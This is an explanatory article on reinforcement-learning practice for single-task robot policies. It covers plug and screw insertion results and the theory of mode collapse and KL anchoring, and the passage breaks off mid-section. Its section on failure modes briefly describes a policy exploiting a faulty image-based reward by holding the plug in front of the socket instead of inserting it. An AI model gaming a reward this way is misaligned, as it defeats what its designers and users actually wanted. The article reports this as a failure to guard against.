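# Robot policies optimised for one repeated task: precision, brittleness and over-optimisation

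## Robot policies, rewards and single-task training

A robot policy is a program, usually a neural network, that turns sensor data such as camera images and joint readings into movement commands. Engineers train the network with imitation learning, reinforcement learning (RL) or, often, both. In imitation learning, the network learns to copy recordings of people doing the job. In RL, the robot attempts the job repeatedly, and a computer adjusts the network to make actions that led to success more likely.

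Training a robot with RL on a single task, such as pushing a plug into a socket, can make it faster than the people who demonstrated the task. But the robot may also learn only one way to insert the plug, fail when someone moves the socket, or push hard enough to damage the plug. These faults have different causes and need different remedies, even though they can look similar at first.

### One plug through the training loop

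*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot on four similar tasks, including plugging a charger into a power strip. During each attempt, the policy receives an observation, which consists of images from two wrist cameras and one base camera, plus the position and angle of the gripper. From this it computes actions, each a set of 14 numbers that determines how the arms and grippers move for one fiftieth of a second. The policy issues ten actions at a time, known as an action chunk, which cover a fifth of a second of motion before it takes in a new observation.

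The delicate part of the job typically lasts 5 to 20 seconds, or 250 to 1,000 steps. A human supervisor then judges the outcome and enters a reward of 1 for a completed insertion or 0 otherwise. Meanwhile, the computer updates the networks from a stored record of what the robot has done so far, and the next attempt begins. Xu and colleagues ran this loop for 400 to 1,000 attempts per task.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in one attempt:

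$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. RL searches for the policy with the highest average return over many attempts. When the only reward is a 1 at the end, the return is $\gamma^{T}$ for a success and 0 for a failure, so a quicker success scores higher even though the designer rewarded only success. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, for example, an insertion after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 and one after 200 steps about 0.13. This return does not account for force, wear or the route the arm takes.

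One number after several hundred actions gives little clue as to which of them mattered. Many RL methods therefore train a second network, the critic, which estimates how much return will follow if the robot takes a given action in a given situation and then carries on with its current policy. Writing that estimate as $Q(s_t, a_t)$, training pushes it towards agreement with the estimate one step later:

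$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx r_t + \gamma \, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

The final reward of 1 thus spreads backwards through the attempt. The moment just before the plug is fully inserted gains a high value first, then the moment when the prongs line up with the holes, then the approach. The policy update shifts the robot towards actions that the critic scores highly. But the critic has learned from only a few hundred attempts, so its scores can be wrong.

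The reward can also come from a reward model, a network that scores the robot's performance from images, instead of from a human supervisor. This saves labour but adds another component that can be wrong.

### Copying, practising and replaying

The mathematics of imitation learning is quite different. The robot's teachers steer it by remote control, which roboticists call teleoperation, and the training data record what the robot observed ($o$), what instruction it had ($\ell$) and which action the human chose ($a$). Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to raise the probability of the human's choices:

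$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a \mid o, \ell)\right]$$

This formula has no term for success, so if the demonstrator hesitates in front of the socket, the network learns to hesitate too. RL's objective rewards success but makes no reference to a demonstrator, so it doesn't train the policy to move as a person would.

Robots are commonly trained by imitation first and then by RL, as *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* already noted in 2019. Xu and colleagues, for example, collected 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations per task before any practice began. Imitation comes first because an untrained robot moving a charger at random would almost never hit the socket, and it can't learn from a reward that is always 0.

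Conventional industrial robots use neither method. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, a trained worker sets up most robot systems with a handheld control called a teach pendant. The worker moves the arm through the intended path, the controller stores a series of positions, and the robot then repeats them. OSHA (1987) called this the teach-and-repeat technique. Such a robot may well have feedback, but mostly about its own position and movement. In an older description from OSHA, sensors on a servo-controlled arm monitor the position and speed of its joints, and the controller compares these with the stored values. If the socket is five millimetres to the left of where it was during programming, the arm still moves precisely to the old position.

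According to the manual, the robot's movement is predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant. Some installations relax that condition with cameras or contact sensors. A learned policy goes further by computing every movement from current images, so in principle it can follow a socket that moves. Experiments are needed to determine whether it still does so after hundreds of repetitions with a socket that hardly ever moved.

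### Generalists, specialists and the reasons for specialising

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. It is built on a network already trained on images and text. Most VLAs are meant to be generalists, which are policies trained to do many tasks, while a specialist is a policy trained to do one.

Several later experiments start from $\pi_{0.5}$, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Black, Brown and colleagues (*$\pi_{0.5}$*, 2025) trained it by imitation on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, and on a much larger amount of other data. In the first training phase, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other kinds of robot and the web. When tested in three real homes that were not in the training data, it put dishes in the sink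 and laundry in the basket fairly consistently.

A policy that can attempt many tasks may not do any of them reliably. *RoboChallenge* (2025) set up a public platform for testing policies on real robots, and *StarVLA-$\alpha$* (2026) reports results for 11 of its tabletop tasks. The average success rate was 12.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 33.6% for StarVLA-$\alpha$, a newer VLA. Scores for partial progress were higher, at 27.6 and 54.5, so the robots often completed part of a task before failing. *Beyond Policy Patches* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern within long tasks, where VLAs can manage the easy stages but still fail in the short phases that demand precision. Xu and colleagues place the difficulty in "the last millimeter".

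Speed is the other complaint. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) compares times for plugging in an Ethernet cable. The median human operator, working by remote control, took 146 steps, or just under three seconds. The company's VLA $\pi_{0.6}$, a later model in the same series, took 228 steps, or about four and a half seconds, even after extra imitation training on that task.

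That might be tolerable for a household robot, but a robot at a work station repeats its task thousands of times a day, as Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* points out. Humanoid, which builds robots for factories and warehouses, has therefore set itself a target of 99.9% success at human speed or better. At 3,000 insertions a day, a 99% success rate leaves 30 failures for someone to clear up, and 99.9% leaves three. Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) add in *FIERCE* that a large general model can be slow to respond and expensive to run, and that a compact specialist can do the one job without it. Physical Intelligence has also offered specialisation commercially since October 2026, letting customers upload their own data and fine-tune its models (train them further) for their own robots.

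Humanoid also argues that a model that copies demonstrations cannot exceed the demonstrator's speed or quality. That is roughly right when the demonstrators are human, but too strong as a general rule. Ai, Amin and colleagues (*$\pi_{0.7}$*, 2026) trained a single general model that matched the company's RL-trained specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and completed more laundry and boxes per hour. It learned largely by imitation, but some of the behaviour it imitated came from those specialists, which had already practised the tasks. Performance dropped when the researchers left robot-generated recordings out of the training data.

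Using RL and specialising a policy for one task are separate choices. *RoboChallenge* used imitation to train both specialist policies, on all the demonstrations for a single task, and generalist policies, on about 50 demonstrations from each of many tasks. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) used RL on the pooled experience of a fleet of robots to improve one general policy, which reached an average success rate of 95%. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) cautions that gains from RL may be limited to the task the robot practised, and finds broader improvement when the robot practises more tasks.

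| | One task | Many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | *RoboChallenge*, task-specific setting | $\pi_{0.5}$; *RoboChallenge*, generalist setting |
| **RL** | The charger policy of Xu and colleagues | The fleet policy of *Learning While Deploying* |

If an RL specialist fails on a new socket, the cause may be the reward or the training on a single socket. A policy trained to copy demonstrations at the old socket might have failed too, so only a comparison along the left-hand column can show which was responsible.

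### Five failures, one plug

Mode collapse is the loss of alternative ways of doing a task. Suppose the human demonstrators brought the plug in from the left about half the time and from the right otherwise. After practice, the robot always comes in from the left. Its success rate may be perfect, so nobody notices the change until an object, such as a coffee mug, blocks its path on that side.

Overfitting means doing well under the practice conditions and much worse outside them. Suppose the power strip was taped to one spot on the table, under one lamp, for all 1,000 attempts. The robot would nearly always succeed there, but if someone moved the strip a few centimetres, the prongs would hit bare plastic. Overfitting can happen without reward optimisation. Zhang and Anwar, who argue for specialist robots on a University of Southern California robotics blog, note that minor changes to the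 scene or the task can cause even the strongest VLAs to fail.

A robot can also exploit a faulty reward. For example, a reward model might use a camera image to score whether the plug is in, and give full marks whenever the plug covers the socket in the image. Holding the plug in front of the socket would then earn as much as inserting it, and take less time. Tan and colleagues give a subtler example. Pushing a misaligned connector towards the socket looks like progress but makes a jam more likely, so it helps to pull back and realign, even though that looks like a setback. Over-optimisation means raising such a score past the point where it still tracks what the designers wanted.

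The reward can also omit physical side effects. A supervisor correctly enters a 1 when the plug is in, even if the robot rammed it into the socket. After some thousands of repetitions, the socket is loose and the gripper is worn. Jiang and colleagues mention a milder problem, jitter in the actions of RL specialists, which other policies can pick up by copying them. Omitting these effects could be called a faulty reward too, in a broad sense, but a better success detector would not prevent the socket wear, as it would a falsely reported insertion.

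Finally, the robot can forget other skills, regardless of how well it inserts the plug. For example, it can no longer open a drawer on request, as it could before practice. This usually happens because the same network weights serve many skills, so updates that improve the insertion disturb the others.

Mode collapse, overfitting and forgetting can each occur without the others. A robot that only approaches from the left may still track the socket all over the table, which is mode collapse without overfitting. Another may keep several approaches that all work only where the socket was taped down, which is overfitting without mode collapse. Xu and colleagues prevented forgetting during RL by freezing the large model and training only small added networks. However, the large model had already been trained by imitation on the single task, so any skill it lost would be due to imitation rather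 than RL.

Much of the evidence on these failures comes from simulation, particularly from LIBERO, a suite of 130 simulated manipulation tasks with written instructions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) built it to study how well a robot that learns tasks one after another retains earlier ones. Their example is a robot that can fetch juice from a fridge until it learns something new. Three groups of ten tasks vary one thing each (where the objects are, which objects they are, or what the goal is), and the other hundred mix these. Every task comes with 50 human demonstrations. This design makes LIBERO convenient for measuring overfitting and forgetting. It is much less useful for measuring physical side effects, because it judges success by a logical condition, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and ignores how hard the robot put it there.

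## How practice on one task makes a robot fast and precise

In the charger robot, Xu and colleagues froze the large model, $\pi_{0.6}$, which has several billion parameters. The small networks that learn from practice are the critic and an actor, which outputs the robot's movements. For three of the four tasks, each has two layers of 256 units. They are small enough to update hundreds of times a second, whereas retraining the whole VLA after every attempt would be slow and would need far more data than a few hundred attempts supply.

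### From camera images to one vector

A small network can't learn to interpret camera images from a single 0 or 1 per attempt. The VLA already converts the images into a long list of vectors, called embeddings, which encode what is in the scene and where. RL Token adds an encoder that compresses this list into one vector, the RL token, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the list from it. Both learn from the demonstrations, by reducing the reconstruction error:

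$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ro}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left\| \hat{z}_i - z_i \right\|^2\right]$$

Here $z_1, \dots, z_M$ are the VLA's embeddings, and $\hat{z}_i$ is the decoder's estimate of the $i$-th one, based on the token and the preceding embeddings. The decoder would make larger errors if the token left out the plug's position, so training teaches the encoder to include it. After this stage the encoder is frozen too.

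Practice then concentrates on the hard part of the task. The VLA picks up the plug and brings it near the socket, and a human operator decides when to hand control to the actor. The VLA still proposes each chunk of ten actions. The actor receives this proposal, along with the RL token and the robot's joint or gripper readings, and outputs its own chunk. The operator can take over by remote control if the robot gets stuck, and records at the end whether the attempt succeeded.

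Chunks also help the critic. It estimates the return of ten actions at once, so its training target looks ten steps ahead:

$$Q(x, a_{1:10}) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{10} \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^{10} \, Q(x', a'_{1:10})$$

where $x$ is the actor's view of the situation (token plus readings) and $x'$ is the situation ten steps later. A phase of 250 to 1,000 steps becomes 25 to 100 decisions, and the final reward has that many fewer links to travel back along. To squeeze more from each attempt, the program also stores overlapping chunks that start two steps apart, which yields about 25 training examples per second of movement.

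### The trade between value and distance

The actor's training minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[-Q(x, a) + \beta \, \| a - \tilde{a} \|^2\right]$$

The first term falls when the critic gives the actor's chunk $a$ a higher score. The second grows with the squared distance between that chunk and the VLA's proposal $\tilde{a}$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how much this distance costs. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero shows where the balance lies:

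$$a = \tilde{a} + \frac{1}{2\beta} \nabla_a Q(x, a)$$

So the actor keeps the VLA's proposal and adds a correction in the direction that raises the critic's score fastest. If small changes in movement don't affect the score, as may be the case well above the socket, the actor leaves the proposal unchanged. Where the prongs meet the holes and a millimetre determines whether the plug goes in, the score changes steeply and the correction is larger. A high $\beta$ shrinks every correction, and with $\beta$ at zero the actor relies on the critic alone. This is a simple form of anchoring. Other methods penalise the difference between two probability distributions instead of two actions.

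When the operator takes over, the human's action replaces the VLA's proposal in the stored data, so the penalty then pulls the actor towards the human correction. An actor that receives a decent proposal and is penalised for departing from it may just copy it. To guard against this, the program blanks out the proposal in half of the training examples, so the actor has to generate a movement without it.

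On the Ethernet task, Xu and colleagues removed these components one at a time. Setting $\beta$ to zero caused the largest drop in performance. Replacing the token with a standard image network halved throughput, the number of completed tasks per unit of time. A version that chose single actions instead of chunks couldn't reliably match the VLA it started from. Without the VLA's proposal as an input, the actor eventually matched the full system, but it learned more slowly and failed more often during training.

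### Results on screws, zip ties and plugs

Xu and colleagues tested each policy 50 times per task on the hard phase alone, from slightly varied starting positions. The VLA already inserted the charger and Ethernet plugs fairly reliably, and RL made the hard phase of those tasks about three times faster. The VLA was less reliable at the other two tasks, threading a zip tie through its slot and guiding an electric screwdriver onto a tiny M3 screw. The screwdriver's tip was ten centimetres from the robot's grip, so any rotation moved the tip much further than the gripper. RL raised the success rate on the screwdriver task from 20% to 65%.

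The policies were also tested on complete attempts, in which the VLA did the earlier stages and delivered the screwdriver or zip tie in whatever position it reached. Success rates were lower overall because errors in grasping and lifting carried over, but RL still improved them by 40% on the screw task and 60% on the zip tie, presumably in percentage points. For these tests, the robot had practised the hard phase first and then complete attempts as well. Even in the easier setting, about a third of screw attempts still failed, while Humanoid wants a 99.9% success rate.

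Practice on each task was brief, producing between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets. The Ethernet policy needed 15 minutes of data, which took two hours to gather.

That policy is also the one that beat the human operators. According to Physical Intelligence, its median attempt took 66 steps, or 1.3 seconds, which is less than half the operators' time and under a third of the VLA's. Half of its attempts were faster than every demonstration in the dataset. The gain over the VLA was smaller when measured by the mean, about a factor of two, though a few slow attempts can pull up a mean. The operators worked by remote control, and nobody timed them plugging in the cable by hand.

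Two other methods, given the same amount of practice data, reached a similar success rate on the Ethernet task but remained much slower. DAgger trains the VLA to copy the human corrections made during practice. DSRL, an RL method, leaves the VLA unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it, so it can only select among movements that the VLA could already produce.

Two groups outside the company have since tested RL Token as a baseline for their own methods. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on three tasks: putting away a pair of scissors, inserting a screw into a nut and slitting open a taped box. A VLA trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in 48 of 90 trials, and RL Token raised this to 74. Their own method, which also updates weights inside the VLA, succeeded in all 90, even when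 it changed only one layer, or about 1% of the weights. They had trained the starting VLA on 10 to 20 demonstrations per task, whereas Xu and colleagues had hours of demonstrations. Poor proposals from the VLA probably limit RL Token more than their method, because RL Token edits those proposals but leaves the VLA frozen.

In *eRLT*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on connectors. RL Token raised success from 70% to 100% on a ribbon cable, but only from 30% to 50% on a USB plug. The robot often stopped improving while a small offset remained between plug and port, barely visible but enough to block the insertion. They attribute this to the token, which learns to reconstruct the VLA's embeddings in general and may lose details that matter for the task. When they trained the token to predict the demonstrators' actions instead, and adjusted it further during practice, success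 on the USB plug reached 90%. Each percentage comes from ten attempts, and the robot had only 80 to 90 practice attempts per task, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Both groups found that RL Token improves on its starting policy but is less reliable than their own alternative.

### What the missing language input means

Each of the four tasks had one fixed instruction, so Xu and colleagues left the embeddings of the instruction's words out of the RL token. The actor and critic therefore don't receive the instruction directly. If a user asked the robot to plug the charger into a different power strip, the VLA would still receive the new instruction and might propose a different movement, but the actor would then adjust that movement using corrections learned for the original task.

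The method could handle language, since the same encoder could also compress the word embeddings, as Xu and colleagues point out. But including them would have achieved little here. An input that is identical in every attempt can't help predict which attempts succeed, so nothing in training would make the networks respond to it. RL neither causes nor fixes this limitation, which comes from the narrow practice conditions and also affects imitation on a single instruction.

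### Learning without a large model

RL Token grew out of earlier work that used small networks and no VLA. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presented HIL-SERL, a system that starts each task almost from scratch. A small network already trained on ordinary photographs processes the camera images. People provide 20 to 30 demonstrations, then watch the robot practise and correct it with a hand-held controller, often at first and less as it improves. A separate image classifier, trained in advance on examples of success and failure, supplies the reward.

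The tasks included assembling parts of a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard, fitting a timing belt with two arms, and knocking a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of practice. The researchers compared RL on most tasks with a version of DAgger that had the same number of attempts and a similar number of human corrections. They compared it with plain imitation for flipping an object in a pan and for the Jenga whip, where corrections would have been impractical.

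| Task | Practice (hours) | Success, imitation | Success, RL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip in a USB cable | 1.25 | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Mount a shelf's top panel | 1 | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit a car dashboard part | 2 | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
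| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

Averaged over all the tasks, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time and took 9.6 seconds, while RL always succeeded and took 5.4 seconds. Each figure in the table comes from 100 trials. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still succeed in all 100 about once in twenty tries, so this is too few trials to show whether a robot would meet a factory's target.

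HIL-SERL does not penalise the robot for straying from a reference movement, although RL Token needed that penalty more than any other component. Instead, it restricts the robot to choosing one action at a time, ten times a second, rather than 140 numbers at once, and to staying inside a limited region, with a person ready to intervene. When Xu and colleagues ran HIL-SERL on their Ethernet task at 50 actions a second and without such a region, it failed to learn.

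Luo and colleagues also tested the trained robots by moving the motherboard during an insertion, bending the timing belt out of shape and forcing grippers open in the middle of a task. They filmed the robots adjusting, grasping the part again and finishing. These were demonstrations, and they reported no success rates for them. Part of this robustness came from how they set up the practice. Each attempt started from a random position, and the robot's readings gave its position relative to that starting point, so the target was effectively in a new place every time and the policy couldn't memorise a fixed location. Luo and colleagues add that they didn't randomise conditions extensively or test the robots in unstructured environments. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), later systems of this type do not explicitly address changes in what the cameras see. Researchers still compare new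 methods with HIL-SERL, as in *ReF-HIL* (2026), which tries to make better use of the human corrections.

### Training the whole model

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$*, instead trained an entire VLA on its own experience. Their method, RECAP, is designed for tasks that take minutes, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the robot succeeds, and a failure adds a large penalty, so the attempt that succeeds soonest has the highest return.

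Instead of a critic that scores particular actions, RECAP trains a value function $V$, which estimates from the camera images how much return is still to come. On a successful attempt, that is minus the number of steps left. The method then computes the advantage of each action, meaning how much better things went than expected over the next $N$ steps:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

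If the value function estimates that 100 steps remain, and 20 steps later it estimates 70, the advantage is −20 − 70 + 100 = 10, which means the robot is ten steps ahead of the first estimate. If the robot had fumbled the coffee handle and the second estimate had been 95, the advantage would be −15.

The VLA then learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, much as in imitation learning, but each action comes with a text label that marks its advantage as positive or negative. Human corrections are always labelled positive. When the robot is deployed, the label is fixed at "positive", so the model produces the kind of action that tended to turn out better than forecast. RECAP repeats this in rounds of practice and retraining. Each round of retraining starts from the original pretrained model, because continuing from the previous round's model risked gradual drift.

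Amin and colleagues report that throughput on T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts, with no human corrections. Boxes took two rounds of 960 attempts, 360 of them with corrections. Box throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. On espresso making and a harder mix of laundry, practice more than doubled throughput and cut failures by about half. Two more widely used RL methods, given the same T-shirt data, did little to improve on their starting policy, so the data alone don't explain the gains.

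In another test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often got it wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time. RL removed a specific mistake without a human demonstrating the fix, though the test covered only one shirt laid out in one way.

The longest demonstration was of espresso. The paper reports 13 hours of continuous operation, but Physical Intelligence's *$\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$* post (2025) describes the robot making drinks from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which would be 18 hours. The post does not give the number of drinks, so the run is evidence of endurance, and the measured success rate of a little over 90% is the better guide to reliability. The post also shows the robot assembling 59 boxes for a chocolate factory and folding 50 items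 of laundry in a home. The laundry run is more informative about new conditions because neither the clothes nor the home had been part of the training. RECAP's practice on diverse laundry had covered eleven types of garment, a much wider range than one socket on one table.

### Why practice goes beyond copying

A robot policy trained by imitation makes small mistakes, and each one changes the situation it faces next. If the plug catches on the rim of the socket, the cameras show a scene that skilled demonstrators rarely produced. The policy has few examples to copy there, so it is more likely to make another, worse mistake. A policy that errs in 1% of its decisions and never recovers will complete a task of 100 decisions 37% of the time. If it recovers from four in five mistakes, it will complete the task 82% of the time, even though it errs just as often.

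When the robot practises, it gets into the missing situations itself. Human corrections can then show it a way out, which is the idea behind DAgger. But in Luo and colleagues' experiments, the imitation policies received about as many corrections as the RL policies and succeeded half as often. People correct inconsistently, and imitation copies good and poor corrections alike. RL evaluates each correction by what followed it. If one led to an insertion and another to a jam, the critic learns to score the first higher. Amin and colleagues add that corrections can fix obvious mistakes but do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

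This doesn't always produce a large gap in reliability. On the Ethernet task, where the VLA was already competent, DAgger succeeded about as often as RL. RL was clearly faster in both comparisons.

RL can also find movements that nobody demonstrated. Before practice, the robot with the Ethernet cable would often approach the port, draw back, adjust and try again, sometimes several times. Afterwards it usually went straight in. If the connector caught, the robot kept pushing and wiggled it slightly, using the give in the parts to slide it in. Xu and colleagues did not find this wiggle in the demonstrations. It arose by chance during practice and became more likely because it led to faster insertions.

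In practice, RL mostly improves on movements close to those it started with. Without demonstrations or corrections, HIL-SERL never succeeded at any of three test tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object in the pan every time, inserted the memory card in 48% of trials and never completed the dashboard task. Amin and colleagues describe RECAP's exploration as largely greedy, meaning that it relies on random variation in the current policy and on human help to find anything new.

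Luo and colleagues plotted where the gripper went at successive stages of training on the memory card task. Its paths were scattered at first but gradually formed a funnel, wide at the random starting positions and narrow at the slot. Inside the funnel, the critic's scores became more sensitive to small changes in the action, which suggests that the critic had learned which movements would bring a stray gripper back on course. Under DAgger, the funnel was fainter and the gripper's positions were more spread out.

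How much a policy's actions still vary after training depends on the task. The memory-card policy still varied its actions widely at the start of an attempt and became precise only near the slot. With the Jenga whip, the robot made nearly the same stroke from beginning to end on every attempt.

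## Why maximising a score favours one way of acting

RL maximises return, and variety alone does not increase it. If a plug goes in equally fast from the left and from the right, a policy that alternates between the two gets the same return as one that always approaches from the left. If the left is slightly quicker, every approach from the right lowers the average return. Training that works as intended can therefore leave a robot with only one way of doing the task.

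### One best action is enough

RL theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. If there are finitely many states and actions, the return is discounted, and the policy always receives the full state, at least one deterministic policy earns the highest possible return from every starting state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* credits this theorem to Richard Bellman (1957), and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on it.

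The reason is short. Let $Q^{*}(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. A policy that picks its action at random gets a weighted average of these values, and an average can't exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q^{*}(s,a) \;\le\; \max_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

Moving all the probability onto a best action never lowers the return, so *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) obtains an optimal policy by choosing an action with the highest $Q^{*}$ in every state.

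Varied behaviour can still be optimal. A task may have several optimal deterministic policies, and *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that one could in principle combine them into a single random policy that covers them all. The theorem also doesn't establish which optimal policy training will reach, if any. Because a robot's positions and movements are continuous, the finite version of the theorem describes the robot only approximately.

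The guarantee can fail when the robot doesn't observe everything that matters. Suppose one of two identical-looking sockets has a bent contact that the camera can't see, and the scene looks the same after every failed attempt. A policy without memory that always tries the left socket succeeds half the time and otherwise fails forever. If it instead picks a socket at random each time, it will eventually succeed. With a reward of 1 for an insertion and a discount of 0.9 per attempt, the first policy averages 0.5 and the second about 0.91. A robot with memory could try left and then right, which averages 0.95 without any randomness. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) proves that memoryless policies never need to randomise on an observation that only one state can produce, but there is no such guarantee for other observations.

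### Two good paths and a bad one

A small example shows how training can favour one of two equally good options. A robot chooses among three paths to a socket. Paths A and B always succeed and earn 1, while path C always fails and earns 0. The policy keeps a number $z_i$ for each path and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. It starts at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its average reward $J$ is 0.8. Gradient ascent on $J$ changes each number in proportion to

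$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

which gives 0.10 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.16 for C. A and B are equally good, but A gains more because the policy already chooses it more often. If training continues in very small steps, the probabilities develop as follows.

| Path | Reward | Start | First gradient | At 99% success | At 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 0.10 | 78% | 90% |
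| B | 1 | 30% | 0.06 | 21% | 10% |
| C | 0 | 20% | −0.16 | 1% | 0.1% |

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, build a general argument on the factor $p_i$. Subtracting the gradients of two outcomes shows how the ratio of their probabilities changes over training time:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,(r_i - J) - p_j\,(r_j - J)$$

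For A and B this is 0.04 at the start. The more common outcome receives the larger update, so it becomes more common and receives a larger share of the next update. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto one outcome is inevitable, even when the outcomes have equal rewards, and that the ratio grows exponentially.

In the example, A keeps gaining on B, as argued above, but ever more slowly, because the factor $r_i - J$ shrinks towards zero for both good paths as C disappears and $J$ approaches 1. Getting from 99% to 99.9% success takes roughly eight times as much training as reaching 99%, and a team that stopped at 99% would still see B on about one attempt in five. The effect also depends on how training updates the policy. The natural gradient, another standard update rule, cancels the factor $p_i$, so in exact calculations A and B would keep their original ratio.

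Their remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, so that rare successes count for more. In the example, the gradients become 0 for A, 0.4 for B and −0.4 for C. B's probability rises until A and B each have half the probability. In general, this method settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards.

Sinha and colleagues added this scaling to GRPO, an RL method that compares attempts within a group instead of training a critic. On a grid with four equally good regions, plain GRPO settled on one, while the scaled version found all four. They also had a language model propose hypotheses that fit given data. With the scaling, the share of valid answers it found rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs and from 32% to 90% for block structures. In a search for drug molecules, the scaled version found 7,371 distinct high-scoring candidates, against 5,695 for REINVENT,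 an established RL method for such searches. Another test had two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. Plain GRPO found both early in training but eventually almost always reached the one with 35 routes, despite a bonus for randomness.

None of these tests involved a robot, and the remedy would be awkward to apply to one. It needs a count of how often each outcome occurs, and Sinha and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over directly to methods that learn from a critic, such as RL Token and HIL-SERL. Every successful insertion also ends with the plug in the socket, so dividing by the outcome's probability does not help keep both left and right approaches unless someone labels them as different outcomes. Even in the grid test, the scaled policy reached both endpoints by only a few of the available routes.

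### What an anchor preserves

Many RL methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_i \pi(i)\, r_i \; - \; \beta \sum_i \pi(i) \log\frac{\pi(i)}{\pi_0(i)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the anchor. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one, gives the optimum:

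$$\pi^{*}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_0(i)\, \exp(r_i / \beta)$$

In the three-path example, the exponential factor is the same for A and B, so they keep their starting ratio of 5 to 3 for any $\beta$. With a weak anchor, C almost vanishes, A ends at 62.5% and B at 37.5%. The penalised objective has only one optimum, so training that converges to it restores the 5 to 3 ratio even if A pulled ahead earlier. For exact ties, the penalty therefore does more than oppose the pressure to collapse, which is all Sinha and colleagues say KL penalties do.

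Exact ties are rare, though. If path A takes 100 steps and path B takes 110, the difference for the charger robot is a fifth of a second. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, their returns are 0.366 and 0.331. The optimal ratio of A to B is then about 2.4 to 1 when $\beta$ is 0.1, 55 to 1 when it is 0.01, and over a thousand trillion to 1 when it is 0.001. This ratio is the starting odds multiplied by the exponential of the difference in return divided by $\beta$, so when the anchor is weak, even a trivial difference in speed produces a nearly complete preference for the faster path.

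This explains why two papers can draw opposite conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, meaning that an option with a positive starting probability never reaches zero. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that this probability can still be too small to matter, and that the penalty preserves any imbalance in the starting policy. If demonstrators approached from the right once in a thousand attempts, rewarding both sides equally will not make that approach more common, however weak the penalty.

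GX-Chen and colleagues correct the imbalance by raising the reward of good but rare options. In the example, adding about $0.51\beta$ to B's reward would give A and B equal probability. They tested this on language models and a model that designs molecules. RL Token's anchor compares movements instead of probabilities, so these ratios don't apply to it directly.

### Counting the routes that survive

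The robotics experiments on this question mostly start from a diffusion policy, a network trained by imitation to turn random noise into a movement over several steps. Different noise can produce different movements in the same situation, so one network can learn both a left and a right approach. To improve the policy with RL, DSRL changes only the noise, while DPPO retrains the network's weights. A residual method freezes the network and adds a learned correction to its output, much as RL Token does.

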